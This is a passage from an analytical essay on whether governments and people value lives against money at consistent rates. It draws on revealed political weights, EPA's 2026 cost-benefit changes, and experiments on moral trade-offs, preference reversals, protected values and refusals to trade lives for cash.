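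A standard simplified formula for top earners illustrates the method. Suppose a party considers raising the top rate by just enough to collect one more euro from the rich if they changed nothing. They will respond by reporting less income, which costs the government aeτ/(1 − τ) euros. Here τ is the top rate, e measures how strongly reported income responds to tax, and a is larger when very high incomes are rarer. If the party thinks the existing rate is exactly right, what the rich lose must matter as much to it as the revenue that remains. The weight on a euro for the rich, relative to a euro of revenue, is therefore

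g = 1 − aeτ/(1 − τ).

If ae is 0.5 and the top rate is 50%, the party gives a rich person's euro half the weight of a euro of revenue. If the top rate is 70%, the weight is about −0.17, which means the party would give up revenue to make the rich poorer.

The method suits the Netherlands because all the major parties submit detailed tax and benefit plans to an official research bureau at each national election. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, 2017) calculated the weights implied by each party's plan. Every party gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. An earlier version (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, 2016) found slightly negative weights on the rich for all parties, because their top tax rates were above the level that raises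 the most revenue.

These weights are hard to believe as moral judgements, because parties across the political spectrum are unlikely to agree that an extra euro matters more to an office worker than to someone on benefits. The negative weights may result from errors in the estimates, since in the example above a top rate of 70% implies a small positive weight if ae is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The parties may also have disagreed with economists about how people respond to taxes.

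Jacobs and colleagues favour a political explanation. They found that the weights hardly differed from those implied by the existing tax system, which suggests that parties mostly propose modest changes to it. Middle-income groups may also have enough political power to shift taxes onto everyone else. The 2016 abstract uses the term "social welfare weights", whereas the 2017 abstract uses "political weights", which seems a better name. The weights describe a tax system as if someone had designed it with them, but they need not reflect anyone's opinion of how much a euro is worth to different people.

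### When an agency stops stating a price

For decades, EPA estimated the health effects of fine particles and ozone and put a dollar value on them. In January 2026, in an economic analysis accompanying new limits on pollution from gas turbines, it said it would stop monetizing the benefits of reducing these two pollutants until it is confident enough in the modelling. EPA (2026) argues that its earlier approach gave the public "a false sense of precision", particularly when analysts multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton.

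EPA says it will continue to quantify emissions, and the analysis reports tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants. It describes illnesses and premature deaths in words, without giving them a monetary value or estimating how many the rule will cause or prevent. But the document does not set the value of a life at zero or abandon monetary values for every kind of risk. The Harvard news article *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) says the agency will consider only the costs to industry, which goes further than the document does. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers and values health effects.

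The turbine rule suggests that declining to state a price doesn't imply a price of zero. It tightens the limit on nitrogen oxides for some new turbines and loosens it for a class of large, efficient ones. EPA's tables imply that, with a 30-year equipment life and a 3% discount rate, the tighter limits cost about $6,500 for each ton of pollution they prevent. The looser limits save operators about $11,300 for each extra ton they allow, mostly in fuel.

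An agency that placed no value on cleaner air would have no reason to impose the tighter limits. Any price between $6,500 and $11,300 per ton fits both changes (about $7,200 to $8,900 at a 7% discount rate), so an observer can calculate an implied exchange rate even though EPA declined to give one. Converting this price per ton into a price per life would require the estimate of deaths that EPA left out. It also may not be the agency's own price, because the law requires EPA to base such limits on the best available system for reducing emissions.

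Leaving out a benefit can still have the same effect as pricing it at zero. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, points out that the administration's estimate of the savings from ending greenhouse gas rules for cars and trucks leaves out all of the rules' benefits. Anyone who judges the repeal by that figure alone values those benefits at zero, whatever officials privately think they are worth.

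The repeal of the power-plant standards in September 2026 doesn't alone show what price EPA puts on a life. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost are worth more than double what EPA expects the repeal to save. That gap could mean that EPA values health at less than half the usual rate. But the agency also says that it distrusts the models that predict how many people will die, so it may value each life at the usual rate and expect fewer deaths. Without the agency's own estimate of deaths, an observer can't tell which explanation is right.

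### Why the implied prices differ

Part of the spread in the American figures is error. Heinzerling found that the list of 587 measures sometimes includes the same measure twice, with estimates from different analysts. Controlling arsenic from glass plants costs $2.3 million per year of life saved in one entry and $51 million in another. Since estimates for a single measure can differ by a factor of 22, officials who approved two measures with apparently different costs per year of life may have expected those costs to be about the same.

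Other values account for some of the rest. Toxin controls also protect ecosystems and prevent non-fatal illnesses, and Tengs and Graham's method counts neither benefit. Suppose a clean-up costs $50 million and saves ten years of life, so it appears to cost $5 million per year of life. If officials would have paid $45 million for its other benefits, they need only value a year of life at $500,000 to approve it. NICE likewise accepts higher costs for treating severe and very rare diseases, and explains why. A government can weigh all of these concerns on one scale.

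Tengs and Graham also discounted future years of life at 5% a year. Heinzerling calculates that, at this rate, a year of life 42 years from now counts as only about an eighth of a year. Cancer often takes decades to develop, so discounting makes controls on carcinogens look much more expensive per year of life saved. Officials who don't discount future lives count more years saved by controlling toxins, so they may be putting the same price on each year as they do for other dangers.

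Another possible explanation is that there is no common scale. If a range of rates is permissible, officials might pay $300,000 for a year of life in one programme and refuse to pay $200,000 in another without being mistaken about either. But the range would have to be extremely wide to explain the largest gaps, and there is direct evidence for the other explanations. The spread is evidence against the claim that governments apply one price per year of life, but it is poor evidence that the goods they are trading have no common measure.

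### A legislature without a price

Even if every official had a precise exchange rate between money and lives, their joint decisions might not follow one. For example, a legislature might have three members from different districts, each of whom cares only about her own district and would pay $8 million to save a life there. Taxes split the cost of every project equally among the districts.

| Project | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
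|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up in district 1 | $30 million | 2 | $15 million |
| Bridge repair in district 2 | $10 million | 2 | $5 million |
| Clinic in district 3 | $6 million | 2 | $3 million |

No project can pass by itself, because two members would pay for it and get nothing. But the member for district 1 chairs the committee, and nothing comes to a vote without her consent. She offers to support the clinic if the member for district 3 supports the clean-up. Each of their districts pays $12 million and gains two lives, worth $16 million to its member, so both projects pass and the bridge repair fails.

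If we treat the legislature as one person, it paid $15 million for one life and refused to pay $5 million for another. No single price fits both choices, even though all three members trade money for lives at exactly the same rate. The implied price depends on who sets the agenda. If the member for district 2 had chaired the committee, she would have paired her bridge with the clinic, and the legislature would have appeared to value a life at between $5 million and $15 million.

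This can happen even if legislators aren't selfish. Suppose three members vote by majority on whether to spend a sum on clean air, hospitals or roads. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers hospitals, then roads, then clean air, and the third prefers roads, then clean air, then hospitals. Clean air beats hospitals by two votes to one, hospitals beat roads by the same margin, and roads beat clean air by the same margin. The majority votes therefore produce no consistent ranking, although every member has a complete one.

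Real governments divide decisions further. Congress passed the law that EPA used to ban a range of asbestos products, and a federal court then overturned the ban, partly because it disagreed with the agency's cost-benefit analysis. If the ban shows that EPA's price for a life was high, the ruling may show that the judges' price was lower, or only that they read the evidence or the law differently. There is no reason to expect the decisions of Congress, EPA and the court to imply a single government price for a life.

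## Experiments on whether people trade values at consistent rates

Wages and budgets rarely show what one person would do if offered the same choice on different terms. In an experiment, a researcher can offer someone the same trade-off dozens of times, changing only the terms, and check whether one ranking fits all the answers. People's answers are often highly consistent when the questions share a format, but the rates at which they trade one value for another often change with the format.

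### Civilians' lives against soldiers' lives

The best evidence of consistency comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a country that is certain to win a war but can end it sooner by bombing civilians. In one scenario, six million soldiers will die if it doesn't bomb, and every four civilians killed will save about six soldiers. The subjects had five options, from killing no civilians to killing four million, and picked the one that felt morally right.

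The usual dilemmas in moral psychology, such as whether to push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers, allow only a yes or a no. The war dilemma also allows compromises, such as killing two million civilians and losing three million soldiers. Each subject faced 21 scenarios, in which killing one civilian saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, and then faced the same 21 with a different description of the people at risk. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

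About 71% of subjects compromised at least once. Guzmán and colleagues then tested each person's answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rules out cycles in revealed preference. A subject could violate GARP up to 152 times, and random answers produced a median of 61 violations. Yet 71% of subjects had no violations in the baseline version, 77% had none when the civilians supported the war, and 78% had none when the soldiers had volunteered.

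Those percentages include the 31% of subjects in the baseline version who gave the same extreme answer in all 21 scenarios, which always satisfies GARP. Someone who never bombs may value a civilian's life at more than seven soldiers' lives, or may refuse to trade at any rate. The choices of the 64% who compromised are a better test of consistency. Of these subjects, 59% had no violations (about 38% of all subjects), and 92% had seven or fewer. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who responded to the terms as the real subjects did on average, but without any individual consistency, and found a median of 45 violations.

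To find the exchange rates behind the average answers, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function that scores each combination of c surviving civilians and s surviving soldiers:

v = α^k · c^(1−k) + (1 − α)^k · s^(1−k).

Here α is the weight on civilians, from 0 to 1, and k is smaller when the answers respond more strongly to the terms. The estimates of k were all close to one half. The number of soldiers that makes up for the loss of one civilian is [αs / ((1 − α)c)]^k, so it depends on how many of each survive as well as on α.

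| Version | Weight on civilians (α) | Soldiers per civilian when equal numbers survive | Share of soldiers saved when each civilian killed saves two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.0 | 67% |
| Neither group willing | 0.61 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.1 | 32% |

The last two columns are calculated from the fitted function. They describe an average, which may not match any individual subject's rates. But the rates move in a sensible direction, because people who chose to take part in a war seem to have a weaker claim to protection from it. Individuals mostly followed the same pattern, and 69% of subjects never spared more of a group when it was willing than when it was not, in any scenario.

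Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind unconsciously builds a temporary "rightness function" for the situation, finds the available option that scores highest, then discards the function. They think it must be temporary because 78% of subjects changed their answers between versions while remaining largely consistent within each. This inference is weaker than the consistency result, because a permanent scale that included willingness would produce the same pattern, just as a person with unchanging tastes buys a coat in winter and a swimsuit in summer.

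They also argue that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy GARP, and that deliberate reasoning could not either, since a subject might have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. This is too strong, because someone who always kills half as many civilians as the scenario allows will satisfy GARP, apart from rounding, for the same reason as the charity trustees who always split their budget in half. Halving can't explain the average answers, because subjects saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them. But it could explain how some individuals satisfied GARP perfectly without weighing lives.

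The published dispute over the experiment is about a rival theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which moral dilemmas set an emotional alarm against harming people in conflict with a deliberate calculation of costs and benefits. Guzmán and colleagues took this to mean that people would never compromise, because Greene had suggested that the alarm cannot be weighed against anything. Greene answered in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment ...* (2023), that his theory leaves room for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues responded in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that he had not addressed their main point, that the compromises satisfied GARP. They are right that his theory needs to explain this, but neither side's argument settles whether the subjects had an exchange rate before they read about the war.

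### When a new question gives a new rate

If people trade values at a consistent rate, their answers should imply the same rate however an experimenter asks the question. Amos Tversky, Samuel Sattath and Paul Slovic tested this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988. One problem compared two road-safety programmes. The first would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the second would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. The first would save 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life.

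About two-thirds of the people who had to choose picked the first programme, which implies a price of at least $614,000 per life. Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same problem with one of the costs missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who writes that the first programme would be worth $40 million, for example, is willing to pay an extra $28 million for 70 lives, or $400,000 each. Nearly all the matching answers implied a price below $614,000, so the two tasks suggest opposite preferences.

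Tversky and his co-authors suggested that people give more weight to the more important attribute when choosing than when matching. A person can choose the safer programme simply because she thinks lives matter more than money, but to fill in a missing cost in a matching task, she has to decide how much more they matter. If this is right, the price of a life inferred from people's choices will tend to be higher than the price the same people would give if asked.

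The effect also occurs when both sides of the trade-off involve killing and saving people. In *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), people compared killing one person directly and violently to save 100 others with killing one person indirectly to save five. When they had to choose, they judged the violent killing more right in 60% of cases. In the matching task, they filled in a missing number of lives so that the two actions would be equally right. Someone who answers that the violent killing would have to save 20 people should consider it the better action when it saves 100. The matching answers implied that the violent killing was better in 92% of cases.

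Different people did the two tasks in that study. In another, 134 undergraduates did both tasks, about two weeks apart. They favoured the violent killing in 86% of cases when matching but 53% when choosing or rating. When each person rated only one kind of killing, the violent kind was rated worse, but people who rated both side by side scored them about the same. Showing the actions together changes nothing morally relevant, unlike replacing conscripts with volunteers in the war dilemma. In the published version, *Moral preference reversals* (2024), Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment.

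Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar pattern for cancer programmes. One programme in each pair saved more patients, and the other spared patients an unpleasant symptom such as chest pain. Students who answered in both formats favoured the more effective programme in 59% of cases when matching and 44% when choosing or rating. For the pair involving chest pain, 33% switched in the predicted direction and 14% switched the other way, so nearly half of the students gave two answers that no single ranking could explain.

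Some of these reversals are surely errors. Students who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking reversed themselves less often, and nobody checked how many would have switched if they had done the same task twice. But if the students had a fixed ranking and were just careless, they should have switched about equally often in each direction. They switched more often in one direction, so the format seems to have affected how much the symptom mattered to them.

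### Numbers that ignore quantity

A consistent exchange rate also has to stay the same for different amounts. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a 1995 study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips in which people said how much they would pay for car safety devices. One device would reduce the risk of injury by 4 in 100,000 and another by 12 in 100,000. For such small risks, someone with a stable exchange rate should pay almost three times as much for the better device, but on average people offered only about 20% more.

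Baron illustrates the problem with a payment of $100 for a small reduction in risk and $120 for a larger one. The first implies a price of $2.5 million per injury prevented, and the second a price of $1 million. If the pattern continued for even smaller reductions, the implied price would rise without limit. An analyst can therefore get almost any figure by choosing how large a reduction to ask about. Baron thinks that people often answer this way because they consider health more important than money and pay little attention to the amounts of either.

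The subjects were not spending real money, and actual buyers might think harder. But people are also inconsistent about more familiar things, such as their own time. Baron asked 53 people, mostly students, what they would pay to shop half an hour closer to home. Their answers implied that an hour was worth about $22 when they imagined buying a $90 CD player and about $39 when they imagined buying a $270 television. They seem to have judged the extra payment as a proportion of the price, although the time saved was the same in both cases.

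Health economists face a similar problem when they ask people how bad illnesses are, which is one way to set the weights in a QALY. *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier study in which people's ratings put a pea-sized cyst on the hand, needing an aspirin about once a month, at 8 on a scale from 0 for normal health to 100 for death. Taken literally, these ratings mean curing 13 people of such cysts does more good than saving one life.

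In *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996), economics students rated three health conditions and then chose which patients to treat. The researchers used each student's ratings to set the numbers of patients so that the student should have been indifferent. Instead, the students made choices that valued treating the severely ill between ten and 100,000 times more highly than their ratings implied.

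The ratings and choices could be consistent, because the ratings concern how bad an illness is rather than who should get help. Someone may believe that the sickest patients should come first even if treating others would do more good in total. But the students' choices also conflicted with one another, since they treated one therapy as ten times more beneficial than another in some comparisons and 100 times more beneficial in others.

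Baron and colleagues found the same kind of error when they asked only how bad conditions were, so fairness could not explain it. On average, their 20 subjects judged blindness in one eye to be 14% as bad as blindness in both, and blindness in both eyes to be 17% as bad as being blind and deaf. If these judgments were consistent, blindness in one eye would be about 2.4% as bad as being blind and deaf, but subjects who compared the two directly judged it to be 11% as bad on average.

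When Baron and colleagues taught people to make their answers consistent, the answers they gave under different methods of asking agreed more closely, and the improvement carried over from one method to another. Baron quotes the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who found that clients usually feel surer of some answers than others, and can remove a contradiction by changing an answer they don't hold strongly. Consistency checks are therefore useful for anyone who needs a rate, but they may help people either discover a scale or create one. Baron and colleagues also warn that "internal consistency does not imply validity".

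### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet both groups offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. The students ordered the products sensibly, but how much they would pay depended partly on an arbitrary number.

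Later experiments have found smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported very weak effects for ordinary goods. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They also found a smaller effect. We therefore shouldn't assume that a random number can generally triple what people will pay.

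Even a modest effect matters, because it shows that people's values can be consistent without being stable. For example, one student might ask for $4 to listen to an hour of noise and $8 for two hours, while another, who began with a higher number, asks for $6 and $12. An economist who tested either student alone would find consistent values, and could detect the influence of the arbitrary starting number only by comparing people who began with different numbers.

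### A temporary scale or no common scale

Guzmán and colleagues can explain changing rates as the result of people building a new scale when the situation changes. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, think people often have no scale on which to combine the values at stake. They argue that a person can compare options only with respect to some "covering value" (Chang's term), and that no higher scale combines the covering values.

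Walasek and Brown's main example is a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The choice is easy if the university cares only about research or only about teaching. But if it cares about both, they say, nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh three points of teaching. The university can decide on one value alone, or it can count how many values favour each candidate. Both methods require knowing only who ranks higher on each value, not by how much.

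They do allow trade-offs between attributes that serve the same value. For example, extraversion and conscientiousness might both make someone a better teacher, so a committee that cares only about teaching can weigh a lot of one against a little of the other.

One person who counts wins can end up with circular preferences, like the circle in the three legislators' majority votes. Suppose someone choosing among three apartments counts wins on location, rent and size. The first beats the second on location and size, the second beats the third on location and rent, and the third beats the first on rent and size. Walasek and Brown think such circles help explain why people's choices in experiments are often inconsistent.

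Changes in the covering value could explain other reversals. Someone may rationally choose sorbet over fries when thirsty and fries over sorbet when hungry. Researchers have also found that adding a third option can reverse someone's choice between the first two, particularly if the new option resembles one of them but is clearly worse. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the attributes partly explain who reverses and when. That fits an account based on rankings, although people who use a common scale could also differ in which attributes matter most to them.

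The psychologist Jonathan Baron has objected that some trade-offs are too easy for values to be incommensurable. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that she could choose this way without a common scale, since a simple rule can also produce systematic choices. She might ignore any risk below a certain size. But if the largest risk she would accept, whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 5, depended on how dangerous the infection was, her rule would start to look like a trade-off.

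The war dilemma is harder for Walasek and Brown to explain. Of any two options, one spares more civilians and the other saves more soldiers, so counting the values on which each option wins always produces a tie. Deciding by one value alone produces only extreme answers. A person who uses only ranks could still compromise by taking the middle option, but the number of soldiers saved per civilian would not affect that choice. It did affect most people's choices, so they must have been weighing amounts.

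Walasek and Brown could answer that civilians and soldiers fall under one covering value, the saving of lives, so their theory allows the trade-off. That is plausible, but it makes the war dilemma a fairly easy test of the one-scale view, because both sides of the trade-off can be counted in lives. A harder test would give people 21 choices between lives and wetland, or between a friend's welfare and their own income, at varying rates. If people compromised, responded to the changing rates and still satisfied GARP, Walasek and Brown would have trouble explaining the result.

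One weakness of the temporary-scale idea is that it doesn't predict when the scale will change. Unlike willingness, being asked to fill in a number is not a good reason to weigh lives differently. If the mind can build a new scale whenever the format changes, the theory predicts little beyond consistency within one format. Walasek and Brown have a similar problem, because they can attribute any reversal to a new covering value. They expect the usual reversals to disappear if an experimenter tells people choosing a smartphone to care most about battery life, but almost anyone would expect that, since the instruction removes most of the conflict.

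### A common currency in the brain

Some neuroscientists think they can see a common scale directly in brain activity. Walasek and Brown review studies in which activity in two brain areas, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, rises with the value of things as different as money, pleasant smells and attractive faces. In one study from 2010, activity in part of the first area tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for views of attractive faces. Critics, including Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv in a 2021 review, answer that people may learn what to do in a situation without computing a value for each option. Hayden and Steven Piantadosi have also shown that a simple rule, which finds the attribute on which the options differ most and decides by that alone, can mimic the choices of someone who maximises utility. Brain activity could therefore correlate with a utility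 that researchers calculate but the brain never uses. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa objects that the rule itself needs a common unit, since otherwise nobody could say whether two jobs differ more in pay or in travel time. That is a good objection to the rule, but it doesn't make the inference from the scans sound. The signal might represent how well an option serves the person's current goal, and the same region could do this for food at lunch and money at work without comparing the two.

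### Was the scale there before the experiment?

A subject in the war dilemma might settle on a rate during the experiment, like the planner who weighed lives against wetland. If her first compromise happens to count a civilian as about 1.5 soldiers and she sticks to that rate, she will never violate GARP. Someone who had used the same rate for years would give the same answers. Guzmán and colleagues' subjects answered all 42 questions in about 15 minutes. Their consistency supports the psychological reading for that session, because it is good evidence that many of them weighed lives on something like one scale throughout, but it cannot show how long they had had that scale.

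*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* describes experiments in which people made rapid choices between morally charged options. Their choices matched the values they endorsed on a questionnaire, and neither a distracting mental task nor a controlled dose of alcohol weakened the match. The participants probably had these priorities before the experiments. But people can have priorities without having exchange rates between their values. Someone may reliably care more about fairness than about loyalty without having any idea how much unfairness would justify a betrayal.

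Researchers could test whether a rate lasts by estimating it from a person's choices and using it to predict her matching answers a month later. The reversals that Landy and colleagues found over two weeks suggest that this method would often fail to predict the exact rate. People might still rank in the same order, so that those who protected civilians most in the first session also did so in the second. In that case, they would have brought something stable to the experiment even if the format determined the exact rate.

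Guzmán and colleagues' public data might also help show whether subjects brought a rate with them or settled on one during the experiment. The scenarios came in random order, so some subjects began with one in which killing a civilian saved seven soldiers, and others with one in which it saved barely more than one. If the two groups used different rates in the remaining scenarios, many subjects probably settled on a rate only after they had started. If the first scenario made no difference, it would be more likely that they brought at least part of the rate with them.

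## Experiments in which people refuse, defer or leave the choice to chance

Subjects in the war dilemma had to pick one of five options in every scenario. Someone who couldn't rank the options could still pick by following a simple rule, and her answers could then look like a settled preference. Other experiments let people refuse a trade, postpone a decision or leave it to a coin toss. Refusing and postponing can mean different things. A person who turns down every sum offered for a child's life seems to have a firm ranking, while one who pays to postpone a choice may have none.

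### Anger at the hospital administrator

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 228 people to judge Robert, the hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's later essay. In one version, Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a boy called Johnny or on other hospital needs. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. In the other version, a tragic trade-off, he has one liver and must choose which of two dying boys receives it. Some people read that he decided quickly and easily, and others that he decided only after much thought. The researchers combined people's answers into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

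| What Robert did | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of keeping the $1 million | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Spent the $1 million on other hospital needs | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Chose which of two boys to save | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Participants thought worse of Robert for taking a long time to decide when money was at stake, even if he saved Johnny, but better of him for it when he had to choose between two boys.

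Tetlock and colleagues explain this with Raz's idea that some commitments forbid comparison. On their account, Robert wrongs Johnny by weighing his life against money at all, and the wrong gets worse the longer he does it. A simpler explanation is that people usually find a decision hard when the options seem close, so if Robert agonises over Johnny and $1 million, he apparently values the boy's life at around $1 million. An observer who would have paid $10 million has good reason to think badly of him. Observers could therefore be angry whether they put a high price on a life or think it can't be priced. Raising the cost of the transplant to $1 billion would help to tell these two groups apart, because observers who put a price on a life should then forgive him for hesitating.

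An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that people disagree about which trades are taboo. Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them about buying and selling things such as body organs, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were barely annoyed. Because people react so differently to the same goods, outrage is a poor guide to whether those goods have a common measure.

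### How far protected values yield

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) define protected values as those that people resist trading for others, especially for money. They propose that these values come from rules about action, so people care about their own part in a transaction and not only its results. In economic terms, someone with a protected value for forests has an infinite exchange rate between forests and other goods, because no amount of anything else would make up for losing a forest.

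Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, doubted that people mean it literally when they say no benefit could justify an action. They read 50 students a list of 13 situations, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, and the students called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. When an interviewer asked for benefits that might justify these actions, the students could often think of some, but they withdrew only about 10% of their refusals. In a later online experiment, some people had to look for counterexamples for half of the items. The share of those items on which they refused all trades fell from 48% to 34%, but it hardly changed for the other half.

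In *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, Poliquin takes such results to show that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". "Weakly" seems too strong, since people stuck to most of their refusals. Poliquin's own study of 76 people also suggests that the format of the question matters. People gave up 17% of their protected values when they had to accept or reject specific trades, such as 100 factory jobs for four species, but only 3% when they had to fill in an acceptable amount and could answer that no amount would do.

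Small risks are a better test of whether a value is infinite. If a life were worth infinitely more than money, even a one-in-a-billion chance of death would outweigh any sum, and nobody should cross a road to collect $1,000. Baron and Leshner found that people were less likely to insist on a protected value when the harm was small or improbable. Those who changed their answers cannot have been applying an infinite rate. They might have had a high but finite rate, or a rule against certain harms that does not cover remote risks.

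Baron and Leshner studied conflicts between two protected values by asking 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut programmes such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. If both programmes had infinite value, neither could outweigh the other. Yet people gave one of them priority in 53% of these conflicts, about as often as they did for programmes they considered open to trade (57%). They were, however, more likely to say that conflicts between protected values could always be avoided.

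People with protected values also tend to treat harm they cause as worse than harm they allow. In one of Baron and Leshner's questions, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but wipe out two others downstream. Anyone who put infinite value on each species should open it, because 18 more would survive. People with protected values were less willing than others to make trades of this kind. They seem to have been following a rule against destroying species, as Baron and Spranca would expect. If so, their refusals don't show how much they value a species.

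### Putting a price on the taboo

An economist can treat moral discomfort as one more cost. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, asked Dutch adults to choose between pairs of health insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and in the number of patients who would die for lack of coverage. The usual model gives each policy a score of

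V = βD + γP,

where D is the change in deaths in thousands, P is the change in the monthly premium in euros, and β and γ are weights estimated from people's choices. Smeele and colleagues add a penalty, τ, when a policy has more deaths and a lower premium than its rival. The penalty applies in one direction only, since paying more to save lives breaks no taboo. They estimate one penalty for policies that cut premiums below their current level and another for policies that raise premiums by less than the rival does.

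The final sample contained 708 people who made 9,912 choices. In the usual model, preventing 1,000 deaths was worth €1.98 a month to the average respondent. With the penalties included, it was worth €0.57. But people would also pay €20.26 a month to avoid a policy that cut premiums but led to more deaths, and €9.23 a month to avoid the milder kind of taboo.

Smeele and colleagues give an example in which policy A cuts premiums by €5 and causes 5,000 more deaths, while policy B raises premiums by €15 and prevents 10,000 deaths. Both models favour B. In the usual model, the difference of 15,000 deaths is worth about €30 a month, which is more than the €20 difference in premiums. In the new model, that difference in deaths is worth only about €9, and the model favours B because choosing A carries a penalty of €20.26.

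The models' estimates diverge when fewer lives are at stake. With the larger penalty, the average person would pay about €21 a month to avoid 1,000 extra deaths and €26 to avoid 10,000. The amount per 1,000 deaths avoided therefore drops from €21 to €2.60. People who take little notice of quantity, like those who priced the car safety devices, would produce the same pattern. So the penalty may partly reflect people noticing which policy causes more deaths but not how many more.

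The new model fits the choices significantly better than the old one, and Smeele and colleagues also find aversion to taboo trades in a second experiment, on organ transplants. But when they divided respondents into groups with different preferences, they set the penalty to zero wherever it came out significantly positive, because their theory is that people dislike taboo trades. This makes the group results weaker evidence for the theory. The model also keeps everything on one scale, so it can describe someone who would pay €20.26 to avoid a taboo trade but not someone who would reject the trade at any price.

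### People who would accept no sum

Many people reject trades between lives and cash at every price they are offered. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people from poor households in Kenya and Ghana for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give out cash (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*). Respondents took the role of a decision-maker for their community. One programme might save six young children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while another saved five children and gave $1,000 to each of ten families. If a respondent kept choosing the programme that saved more children, the interviewer raised the number of families receiving cash under the other programme to 1,000 and then to 10,000, which would cost $10 million.

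685 respondents (37.8%) never switched to the cash. The share was 23.8% in Kenya and 52.1% in Ghana. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that 54% switched at some point and 8% always chose the cash.

The refusers make the average hard to interpret. Redfern and colleagues estimate that respondents valued a child's life at $91,100 on average, but the figure was $14,500 in Kenya and $200,900 in Ghana, and the Ghanaian estimate is so uncertain that it is almost uninformative. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* says that the treatment of the refusers, or "never-switchers", has a large effect on the weights GiveWell uses to compare charities.

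The survey also asked what people would pay for a medicine that cut their own risk of dying by 5 in 1,000 over ten years. After adjusting for local prices, those who understood the risks well enough offered an average of $393 for themselves and $465 for the same medicine for a child under five. These offers don't show that the refusers had a price after all, because people can't offer more than they have. Even a parent who would give up everything for her child's safety has to name a finite sum. People's own means didn't limit their answers in the community task, where the money belonged to someone else.

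Redfern and colleagues found that some respondents refused because they did not trust how the cash would be handed out or spent. GiveWell reports that others said life was sacred and could not be compared to cash, and it suspects that some worried about seeming callous. In an interview published by IDinsight, a man whom it calls Attah said that money helps you take care of life, but "if you don't have life itself; you have a problem".

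IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes new pilots in 2025 in which interviewers gave people time to think and had them explain the task back. These steps made haste and confusion less likely explanations for refusals. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up one more child's life, much as in 2019. Nearly everyone refused any amount when the cash programme would leave a young woman without access to family planning.

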